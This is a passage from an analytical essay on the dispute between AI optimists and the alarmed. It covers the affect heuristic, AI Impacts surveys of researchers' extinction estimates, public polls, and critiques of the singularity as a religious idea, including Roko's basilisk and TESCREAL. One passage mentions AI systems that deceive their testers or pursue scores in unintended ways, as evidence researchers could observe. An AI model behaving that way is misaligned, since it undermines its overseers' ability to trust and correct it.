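The claim that optimists ignore the risks is false of Kurzweil, who publicized the dangers before Joy did and has written about them at length. It is harder to judge for Andreessen. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he discussed a list of possible harms and agreed that AI would help bad people do bad things. But he dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity as a "category error", arguing that a machine is not alive and wants nothing. The alarmed do not claim that AI would have to be alive to kill humanity, so they can fairly complain that he set aside their main argument without answering it.

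The hopeful, in turn, say that events have already refuted the alarmed. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Sacks declared "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to the fear that one AI model would pull far ahead and dominate the rest. Instead, five American companies were competing closely, a situation he called "Goldilocks", though he admitted it could change.

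This was a reasonable argument against anyone who had expected one project to be far ahead of all the others by then. It is not evidence against the fear that companies will lose control of their machines. Five companies in a close race might each take more risks than a single leader with time to spare, which is why Vinge thought competition would favour the more dangerous models.

Andreessen raised a more searching objection in his June essay when he asked what hypothesis people alarmed about AI were testing, and what would prove it false. It is a strong objection to those who expect AI to look safe until it is strong enough to overpower humans, because they can discount any good behaviour. Their claims are easier to test when they predict something researchers can observe earlier, such as AI systems that deceive their testers or pursue a score in ways nobody intended. Similarly, optimists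 who think each new incident is an ordinary engineering fault should be able to describe one that would change their minds.

Readers can judge each side more fairly by its old forecasts than by its slogans, because they can compare forecasts with what happened. But a good record of predicting what AI can do is only indirect evidence about the goals a superintelligence would have.

### Can words do harm?

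Optimists increasingly argue that the warnings are dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sacks thought pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race. Thiel's attacks on people who would stop science make a similar argument. In August, Baker blamed Amodei for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had contributed to opposition to new data centres, and asked him to present a more positive picture.

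Clark and Sacks both imply that they are optimists, and each could call the other a pessimist. Clark defines a technology pessimist as someone who thinks that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is impossible. By that definition, people who insist that AI is just a tool are pessimists. Sacks uses "pessimist" for people who expect the technology to do harm.

Amodei attributed the public's distrust more to a "crisis of trust" than to warnings. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Researchers could test the two explanations by showing some people a warning and others a neutral text, then comparing how the two groups feel about AI. Polls taken before and after well-known warnings would be weaker evidence, because so much else changes at the same time.

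Kahn sides with Amodei on regulation. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must follow many rules, and that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The Chinese laws are a good reply to the claim that China will accept no constraints, though a labelling rule slows a developer much less than a licensing requirement would. The restaurant example is weaker because opening a restaurant costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train an advanced AI. Rules are therefore less likely to leave a city with only two or three restaurants than to leave only two or three AI developers.

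The most serious charges have no comparable evidence behind them. Andreessen's charge of murder depends on how many lives AI will save, and the charge that optimists may get everyone killed depends on a catastrophe that nobody can study before it happens.

### The affect heuristic

Kurzweil's stages and Joy's "rapture" are guesses about what other people think and feel. Psychologists have tested a simpler mechanism that might divide the two camps even if neither acts in bad faith. Dangerous activities tend to bring large benefits, because people seldom tolerate something that is both dangerous and useless. Yet the more useful people think something is, the safer they usually think it is. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people base both judgements on a general good or bad feeling about the thing, a shortcut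 called the affect heuristic.

In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and cigarettes. Half had about five seconds for each rating and the rest had no time limit. The hurried students showed a stronger inverse relationship between risk and benefit ratings, as expected if people fall back on feelings when they have no time to think. For a typical item, the correlation across students between its benefit and risk ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). When the researchers instead correlated each student's ratings across items, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

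In the second experiment, designed to look for a cause, a little over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read short texts about all three and repeated the ratings. One group read only that the benefits were high, another only that the benefits were low, a third only that the risks were high, and a fourth only that the risks were low.

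After reading about high benefits, students on average judged the risks of all three technologies to be lower, although the texts were meant to cover only benefits. Reading about risk also changed how students judged benefits. Students who read that nuclear power was safe lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

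Individual cases varied a lot around these averages. The texts shifted the rating they were aimed at in only half of the 657 cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45 percent of the time, moved the opposite way 23 percent of the time, and otherwise did not change. The complete pattern therefore appeared in fewer than a quarter of all cases. Feelings may not explain all of these cases, because the text on the benefits of nuclear power mentioned that it reduces dependence on imported oil, which a careful reader might count as a lower risk. Still, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two larger studies and a stricter analysis, again found a strong inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit across the three technologies.

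If AI companies followed Baker's advice to Amodei and talked more about cures and less about catastrophe, the public might come to think AI is safer even though the machines had not changed. Frightening talk could mislead people the other way, by making them doubt that AI will cure anything.

Students who rate food preservatives in a few seconds are a poor model for people who have studied AI for twenty years. The weak correlation among the unhurried students suggests that careful thought reduces the effect, but expertise does not seem to remove it. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes a survey of British toxicologists whose judgements of risk and benefit showed the same inverse relationship. They also tended to see more risk in chemicals they felt bad about, even when the question specified an exposure far below regulators' level of concern.

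AI specialists have even less evidence to correct their feelings than toxicologists do, because nobody has data on superintelligence. A researcher who loves the work may think its dangers are remote, and one who has become frightened may stop believing in the cures it might bring. Each would then struggle to explain the other's opinion except as greed or panic, though the experiments did not test how people judge their opponents.

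Yet many of the people in this history do the opposite of what the heuristic predicts. Good in 1965, Yudkowsky in 1999 and Clark in 2025 all expected both enormous benefits and enormous risks. Believing that superintelligence would be extremely powerful raises a person's estimates of both, whereas liking the idea raises the estimate of benefits and lowers that of risks, and disliking it does the reverse. Which influence is stronger among specialists is an open question. To help answer it, researchers could ask AI developers to estimate the risk of extinction, give half of them an account of the diseases AI might cure, and then ask everyone again.

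## How common are hope and fear among researchers?

Many AI researchers are both hopeful and fearful about AI, which would be surprising if people who like a technology tend to play down its dangers. In 2023 about two-thirds of surveyed researchers thought very advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of this hopeful group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

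### What researchers expected in 2023

These figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people answered in October 2023.

Grace's team asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity:

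- extremely good, such as a rapid growth in human flourishing;
- on balance good;
- more or less neutral;
- on balance bad;
- extremely bad, such as human extinction.

A person answering this question can give probability to both good and bad outcomes, for example 40 percent to the best and 10 percent to the worst. Of all respondents, 68.3 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these net optimists, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 percent of the net pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

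AI Impacts concluded that there are few confident optimists or pessimists, and that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". The figures support this better for pessimists than for optimists. Net pessimists made up at most 32 percent of respondents, so no more than about 13 percent of all respondents expected a bad result and gave an extremely good one less than a 5 percent chance. But 36 percent expected a good result and gave an extremely bad one less than a 5 percent chance. Some of them may have answered 4 percent, which is not very confident when the outcome is extinction, and others may have answered zero.

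Between a third and a half of all respondents leaned toward optimism or pessimism but gave at least a 5 percent chance to the opposite extreme. Mixed expectations were common, but so was hope with little fear.

### Did fear double in a year?

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the method and main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and about 10 percent answered. After AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

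In both years the team asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 5% | 10% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50 percent chance of existing | 2047 | 2042 |

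The median, which is the middle answer, doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. One likely reason is that people answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose 52 out of 100 people say 5 percent or less and the other 48 say 10 percent or more, so that the median is 5 percent. If three people change their answer from 5 to 10 percent, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.15 points. Researchers probably did become more worried between the two surveys, but by much less than the change in the median suggests.

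Researchers also disagree more than the median alone shows. When Grace's team combined the answers to three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2 percent. About half of the respondents gave less than 10 percent, a quarter gave between 10 and 25 percent, and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. If the lower half averaged 3 percent and the middle quarter 13 percent, the top quarter must have averaged just over 50 percent. That group would then, on average, have thought such a catastrophe about as likely as not, while many of their colleagues considered it remote. Many respondents were in between, so researchers do not form two separate camps.

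Some researchers who saw a serious risk did not favor slowing AI development. When asked which worldwide pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent of researchers chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. About 51 percent had put the risk of extinction or lasting disempowerment at 10 percent or more. If the same mix of people answered both questions, at least 17 percent saw a risk that large but did not choose a slower pace. But support for a "much slower" pace grew from 5 to 9 percent, and 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety.

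Most of them worried more about other risks than about extinction. Looking ahead thirty years, 83 percent thought the spread of false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, since a person can believe in a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something more certain.

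In a smaller, more recent survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It found that 48.5 percent expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, while 29 percent expected a bad one. About 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. At least 12 percent must therefore have expected a good effect and also found this risk plausible. Nearly 40 percent wanted the most advanced AI developed more slowly. Sandle (2026), apparently writing about the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted development slowed or stopped. With so few respondents, even a perfectly random sample could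 be off by about ten points, so the survey cannot establish how much opinion had changed since 2024.

### Who answers, and what exactly they are asked

Most researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not reply, so the results would exaggerate how worried researchers are if worried people were keener to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds that her team hid the topic in its invitations, paid respondents and sent many reminders. The 2023 response rate was 15 percent, and she cites an analysis suggesting that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tend to get about 10 percent. Of those who started the survey, 95 percent finished it, so few people left after seeing the questions.

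In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues also compared people who answered with people who did not, and they report that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes a biased sample less likely, but two researchers of the same age, sex and country can feel very differently about AI. Even if people who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to answer in 2024 as everyone else, they would still make up 34 percent of all researchers, instead of 51 percent.

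A commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* considered non-response a serious problem and therefore questioned whether the survey was worth its cost. The commenter estimated that AI Impacts had paid participants $138,000, or about $50 each.

Other biases may skew the results in different directions. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But someone who expects rapid progress may fear AI more for that reason, so this bias would not necessarily make the results more hopeful.

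Self-selected samples can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a slightly altered version of the extinction question from the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are more likely than others to be worried about it already.

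The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the choice of respondents. In 2024 the median respondent expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked others about automating every occupation, the median answer was 2098. The gap was wider in 2023, at 69 years. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argued that the contrast makes no sense and that readers should mostly ignore the later date. Answers about risk varied less with wording. In 2023 Grace's team worded the question four ways, and the median answer was 5 percent for three versions and 10 percent for the other.

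### Ten percent of what?

P(doom) is a half-joking name for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. It became front-page news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent.

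Several well-known estimates are close to 10 percent, but they refer to different events.

| Who gave the estimate | What would happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher in 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No time limit | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | About 10% |
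| Experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | Within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

Hubinger's 10 percent is a far more alarming forecast than that of the experts in the last row, whose estimate comes from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* His estimate for the death of everyone implies at least as high a probability of a million deaths over the same period, whereas the experts could consistently think extinction a hundred times less likely than a $100 billion loss. The experts were not unusually carefree. The participant records in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which appears to be the same study, list 272 experts, almost all with at least two years of work on AI risk. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

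Hinton does not claim to have calculated his figure. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects more strongly in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, arguing that scientific claims must be open to disproof or they begin to resemble religious ones.

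Khlaaf is right that nobody can check a p(doom) against events the way we check weather forecasts. If humanity survives, a person who said 1 percent and one who said 40 percent can both claim to have been right. The numbers are still useful for comparing people, as long as everyone means the same event. "I'm worried about AI" could describe either person, though they would probably support very different policies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tries to get around the problem by also asking the same panel many questions about nearer events. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, it then measures their accuracy over time. Good forecasts about the next few years would make someone's longer-term forecasts more credible, but would not confirm them.

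### The group closest to singularitarians

None of these surveys asked whether respondents considered themselves singularitarians. The closest is an older survey from 2012 and 2013, in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller questioned several groups separately for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. One group had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a subject that most AI researchers then avoided but that had long interested singularitarians. Another came from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI.

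Müller and Bostrom used nearly the same five outcomes as AI Impacts later did. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to each outcome.

| Long-run effect of human-level AI | General AI conferences (72 people) | Most cited authors (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 28% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 12% | 19% |
| On balance bad | 12% | 13% |
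| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 24% | 8% |

The conference attendees put the chance of an extremely good or extremely bad result at 52 percent, against 28 percent for the most cited authors, who mostly expected something moderately good. This fits the intelligence explosion school's view that extreme outcomes are likely. The attendees, who were closest to the singularitarians, were both more hopeful and more frightened than the most cited authors, but the difference was much larger for catastrophe than for the best outcome.

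These averages don't show whether the same individuals held both expectations. The averages would be the same if half of the attendees had given 56 percent to an extremely good outcome and nothing to catastrophe, while the other half had given 48 percent to catastrophe and nothing to an extremely good outcome. Only figures for individuals, such as those AI Impacts published for 2023, can rule this out.

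The way Müller and Bostrom found their respondents may also have affected the results. One of the conferences, which they had organized, was about the impacts and risks of general AI, so it probably attracted people who already took the danger seriously. Their letter to the 100 most cited authors named the book in which Bostrom would use the results, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. They asked for replies "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", but 71 people did not reply. The comparison is suggestive, but it is more than a decade old and is weak evidence about people who took up the subject after ChatGPT.

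### Why do informed people disagree?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found that they tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main ideas behind the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

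People may worry less because they do not know the arguments, or they may not read about the subject because they already find it implausible. Field's survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because he measured knowledge and worry at the same time. An experiment could do so by teaching the arguments to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers and then comparing their estimates with the other half's.

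The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were specialists, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. They read each other's arguments and debated for about eight weeks, but neither side moved much towards the other. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent.

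Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the sceptics' views, at least in this group, since they had spent weeks hearing the case for alarm. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. The institute estimated that even one of the best candidates would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. Both sides apparently relied on broad beliefs about how the world works, such as how quickly any technology can change it, and a single piece of evidence seldom overturns such beliefs.

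The sceptics and the worried participants were much closer about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a great fall in population or well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the worried participants' was 40 percent. A large part of their disagreement was therefore about speed. Someone who expects the danger to be centuries away has reason to think people will have time to deal with it.

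Expectations about speed also vary with where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical than those at leading AI companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more, because they see systems that outsiders have not yet tried. But they have also chosen careers that depend on rapid progress, and 25 interviews are too few to tell which factor better explains the difference.

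### Researchers and the public

The American public is much less hopeful than AI experts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, reported by Portfolio, 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults.

This is not because the public expects AI to improve faster. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups' predictions, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of cases. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 percent. In the institute's exercise, the people who feared AI most also expected it to arrive soonest, but many members of the public seem to distrust it for other reasons, perhaps because they expect it to leave them worse off or have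 little faith in the companies that make it.

Americans also take extinction seriously, at least when pollsters ask about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In the poll, 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

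We cannot compare these answers directly with researchers' percentages. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent might well tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely, while another person might call a 10 percent chance "somewhat likely" because it seems high for such an event. Agreeing with a pollster also takes little effort, and the poll did not measure how much people would give up to reduce the danger. In the same poll, 85 percent of people who had used AI chatbots said they found them at least somewhat helpful.

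## Is the singularity a religious idea?

Some critics reject both the hope and the fear. They see utopia and catastrophe as parts of one old story, in which the present world ends and a perfect one replaces it. "Apocalypse" originally meant an unveiling. The Jews and Christians who wrote the ancient apocalypses were hopeful as well as frightened, because they expected God to overthrow their oppressors, remake the world and raise the righteous in glorified bodies. If the singularity is a modern version of this story, people may believe in it for reasons that have little to do with computers.

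The best-known form of this criticism is a joke by the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod, who called the singularity "the rapture for nerds". Many evangelical Christians believe that in the rapture Jesus will lift his followers into the air and leave everyone else behind. Horgan took up the phrase in 2008 in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He considered the singularity a religious vision and wanted engineers to work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead. He also objected on scientific grounds that nobody could copy a mind into a computer, because nobody knew how brain cells encode thoughts. This is a good argument against the idea that minds will be uploaded soon, but it has turned out to be weaker against AI, because engineers built language models without first solving that problem.

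A writer in The Kenyon Review finds the idea of the singularity valuable mainly "as an expression of the anxieties and hopes of an age", and thinks it simply puts human beings in God's place. In *Taking back control of the singularity*, Chace replies that the singularity is not a religion, though a good singularity would give people powers that seem godlike today.

Yudkowsky tried to rule out the religious reading in 2000. His principle of Ultratechnology required singularitarians to see the singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology, which excluded anyone waiting for a mystical transformation. A Wikipedia contributor later added other differences from the rapture, including that the outcome is uncertain, it depends on what people do, and insiders get no special privileges. The first two are real differences, because believers in the rapture do not expect it to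 go wrong and cannot build it themselves. The third fits Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism better than it fits the hopes of all singularitarians. According to the sociologist James Hughes, most of them expected to be among the lucky people who merge with superintelligence.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison more exact by studying the books of Moravec and Kurzweil alongside ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation. He called the movement he found "Apocalyptic AI". *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarizes its four main beliefs. The table compares them with the older stories and with MIRI's present position, which Geraci's theory was not designed to describe.

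| Belief | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | MIRI since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world is divided in two | Good against evil | Mind against body, software against hardware | No such division needed |
| The present is unbearable | The faithful suffer under unjust rulers | People learn slowly and die | The main threat is a future machine |
| A new world is coming | God's kingdom | A universe filled with computation | Extinction, unless people stop |
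| People will have new bodies | The righteous rise from the dead | People upload their minds | No promise of this |

Geraci also finds a similar order of events in Revelation and Apocalyptic AI. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world is destroyed and the New Jerusalem appears. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first creates a paradise on Earth, and then machine life replaces biological life and spreads through space. Moravec called this spread a "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil wrote of the universe "waking up".

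The theory fits Moravec and Kurzweil well because Geraci based it on their books. It fits the alarmed badly, because they describe a future in which everyone dies and no one is saved, and they ask others to prevent it. But Yudkowsky's earlier hope for Apotheosis was much closer to the pattern, so the theory may describe what some of the alarmed used to believe better than what they believe now.

Similar beliefs can also have a common cause without one being copied from the other. Most people don't want to die, so both a religion and a research programme may promise longer life. Some links are direct, however. The Mormon Transhumanist Association regards the singularity as a fulfilment of Mormon prophecy, though its members are a minority among transhumanists. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment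 rather than divine intervention, and only 8 percent were Christians.

### Which beliefs make people act?

Hughes, who founded a transhumanist institute with Bostrom, compares the singularity with religion as an insider. His *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008) uses a distinction from Christian theology. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before the thousand-year kingdom begins, usually after terrible suffering, so people can do little except prepare themselves. Postmillennialists believe that people must build a better world before Christ returns. This belief encouraged many nineteenth-century Americans to campaign against slavery and alcohol.

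Kurzweil's forecasts can encourage the more passive attitude. He argues that technology kept accelerating through wars, plagues and depressions. If nothing can interrupt the process, people have no need to organize, which Hughes thinks partly explains why the singularity appeals to libertarians. Hughes calls the Singularity Institute's plan "messianic" because a handful of programmers would save everyone by building a benevolent machine, and he considers this a form of magical thinking. The programmers have plenty of work under this plan, but everyone else can do little except donate money.

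By 2012 Hughes was puzzled that people who expected unchecked AI to end in catastrophe seldom did more than donate a few dollars. His description fitted the movement then but fits less well now. MIRI, for example, has asked governments for a treaty since 2024, which relies on the kind of collective action Hughes found missing. The prophecy stayed much the same while the policy changed, which suggests that whether people act on an apocalyptic belief depends less on its content than on whether they think the outcome can still be changed.

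### Wood's "Singularity Shadow"

The futurist David Wood concedes that some advocates think religiously. He has "singularitarian" printed on his business card, but uses the word more loosely than Yudkowsky did in 2000. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, Wood applies it to anyone who thinks that artificial general intelligence is possible, could arrive within decades, would be very hard to control, and might be either "catastrophically dreadful" or "wonderfully beneficial". A person can hold all these views without wanting the singularity to happen.

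In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, he describes seven distortions that surround the idea:

- certainty about when the singularity will arrive;
- certainty about whether it will be good;
- hype about particular methods, people or companies;
- complacency about the risks;
- the use of one word for several different ideas;
- opposition to all regulation;
- neglect of nearer problems such as climate change.

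Of the faults Wood describes, certainty about when the singularity will come and certainty about how it will turn out are the most like religion. He thinks it reasonable to give general AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050, but he compares people who insist on a narrow range of dates to the Bible scholars who calculated that the rapture would take place in 1843. He also criticizes people who are sure of doom or sure of success, since both beliefs make people fatalistic. Outsiders notice these faults, he says, and wrongly dismiss the whole subject.

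The shadow covers some of the movement's most important members, which weakens this defence. Chace names two of Kurzweil's books as "prime examples" of dogmatic overconfidence. If Kurzweil, the best-known advocate, belongs in the shadow, outsiders can reasonably treat its faults as typical of the movement.

How people respond when a predicted date passes is a better test of whether they hold a belief on faith. The followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ in 1843 and then in 1844, and their movement broke apart when he did not come. The Extropians moved their date back by almost twenty years. A forecaster may have good reasons to do this, but should explain what new evidence justified the change and become less confident in the method that failed. In 2002, years before his own deadline, Yudkowsky abandoned his plan for a superintelligence because he had found a flaw in the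 argument, which someone who held to a prophecy on faith would have had no reason to do. Kurzweil has kept his main dates of 2029 and 2045, which have yet to be tested.

### Singler among the hopeful and the frightened

While Geraci worked mainly from texts, the anthropologist Beth Singler observed two communities. Her example of hope was a two-day transhumanist conference she attended in 2016 at an old British university. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates organized it, and 50 to 60 people came on the busier day, about four men for every woman. Singler took part in the discussions and joined a group for newcomers.

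One speaker, whom Singler calls E, told the audience that they had an urgent duty to end suffering in all sentient beings. He wanted to use technology to make people happier from birth. Others asked whether this would lead to the drugged, obedient population of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. E answered that low moods go with defeat and submission, so happier citizens would be more active and harder to dominate. When Singler suggested that the society's search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, its members strongly denied it.

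For an example of despair, she read discussions on LessWrong without joining in. In a 2016 survey of the site's users, 84 percent of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views. Singler concentrated on "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in 2010 and that other people named after a mythical creature whose gaze kills. The argument runs roughly as follows:

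1. A future superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible would want to exist as early as possible.
2. It would therefore want people in the past to have worked hard to create it.
3. To give them a reason, it might punish anyone who knew it could exist but did not help, by simulating that person's mind and tormenting the copy.
4. Anyone who has read this far now knows, and is therefore at risk.

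Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Others on the site compared the idea to what they had learned about hell in Sunday school, or to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite.

The argument fails for much the same reasons as Pascal's. We can just as easily imagine a machine that punishes people who *did* hurry, and the two threats cancel out. The punishment would also come too late to change what anyone had done, so a machine that wanted to do good would have no obvious reason to carry it out. Roko needed an unusual theory of rational choice, in which the machine carries out its threat because people in the past could have predicted that it would. Still, the episode is awkward for the Wikipedia contributor, whose list of differences from the rapture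 included "no revenge against non-believers".

Geraci and Robinson summarize Singler as concluding that both hope and fear come from anxiety. E's utopia started from distress about suffering in the world, and both communities turned their feelings into calls for action. Yudkowsky's account of his own anger at daily deaths fits this claim. But the claim is so broad that it would also cover a campaign for clean water, since people rarely try to improve things they are content with.

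Singler chose her two cases to illustrate hope and despair, so they cannot show how common either was. The basilisk is also an odd choice for the despairing side, because fear of it would make people build AI faster, while the fear of extinction that MIRI describes is a reason to stop. Singler suggests that AI disturbs people because they perceive a mind where they do not expect one. That may explain the frightened comments she collected under a video of a leaping robot. It explains less about Yudkowsky's fear of a machine that pursues a goal efficiently, whether or not anyone would say it has a mind.

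### What a resemblance can prove

The comparison with religion helps explain why people with an unusual forecast form close communities, tell stories of conversion and give away a fixed share of their income. Effective altruists who pledge at least 10 percent are making something like a secular tithe. The comparison may also explain why people in the movement talk so much about paradise and extinction and so little about moderate outcomes. But someone who expects an intelligence explosion could predict extreme outcomes for that reason alone, without any religious influence.

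*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a "techno-utopian dream" in which technology mends a broken world and frees the mind from the body. The resemblance between this dream and an old religious hope only partly justifies concluding that forecasts about AI are less likely to be true.

Explaining why people believe a forecast can cancel the weight of their opinion, but it gives no evidence that they are wrong. Suppose someone gives a forecast a 10 percent chance, and then learns that many informed people believe it. If informed people are four times as likely to believe such a forecast when it is true as when it is false, its chance rises to 31 percent. If the person then decides that the forecast appeals to religious feelings, so that people are only 1.5 times as likely to believe it when it is true, the chance falls to 14 percent. Even if belief were no evidence at all, the chance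 would only return to 10 percent.

Critics can add that every earlier prediction of the end of the world has failed, which is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk. But these failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Most earlier prophets also relied on scripture or visions, while people alarmed about the singularity describe a mechanism that others can examine.

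The Kenyon Review remarks that not even H. G. Wells, writing in 1914, could have predicted the century that followed. That year he published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which countries destroy cities with "atomic bombs" and the survivors establish a peaceful world state. The plot follows the pattern of an apocalypse, with paradise after disaster. Wells was broadly right about the weapon, though the peace he imagined did not follow. A reader who dismissed the whole book as disguised religion would have been seriously wrong about the bombs.

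### TESCREAL: one movement or several?

At the conference where Singler spoke about her research, Syed Mustafa Ali criticized Geraci for leaving out race and colonialism, according to Geraci and Robinson. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later made a similar complaint central to their own theory. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Here, cosmism means a modern hope of spreading minds through the universe, rationalism means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism means the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority.

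In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these seven views form a single "bundle" that drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists four things Gebru and Torres think the views share: roots in eugenics and overlapping membership today; a belief in both utopia and apocalypse; discriminatory attitudes, especially an obsession with IQ; and support from very rich people. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, mocks company heads who promise utopia "any day now" in return for trillions of dollars.

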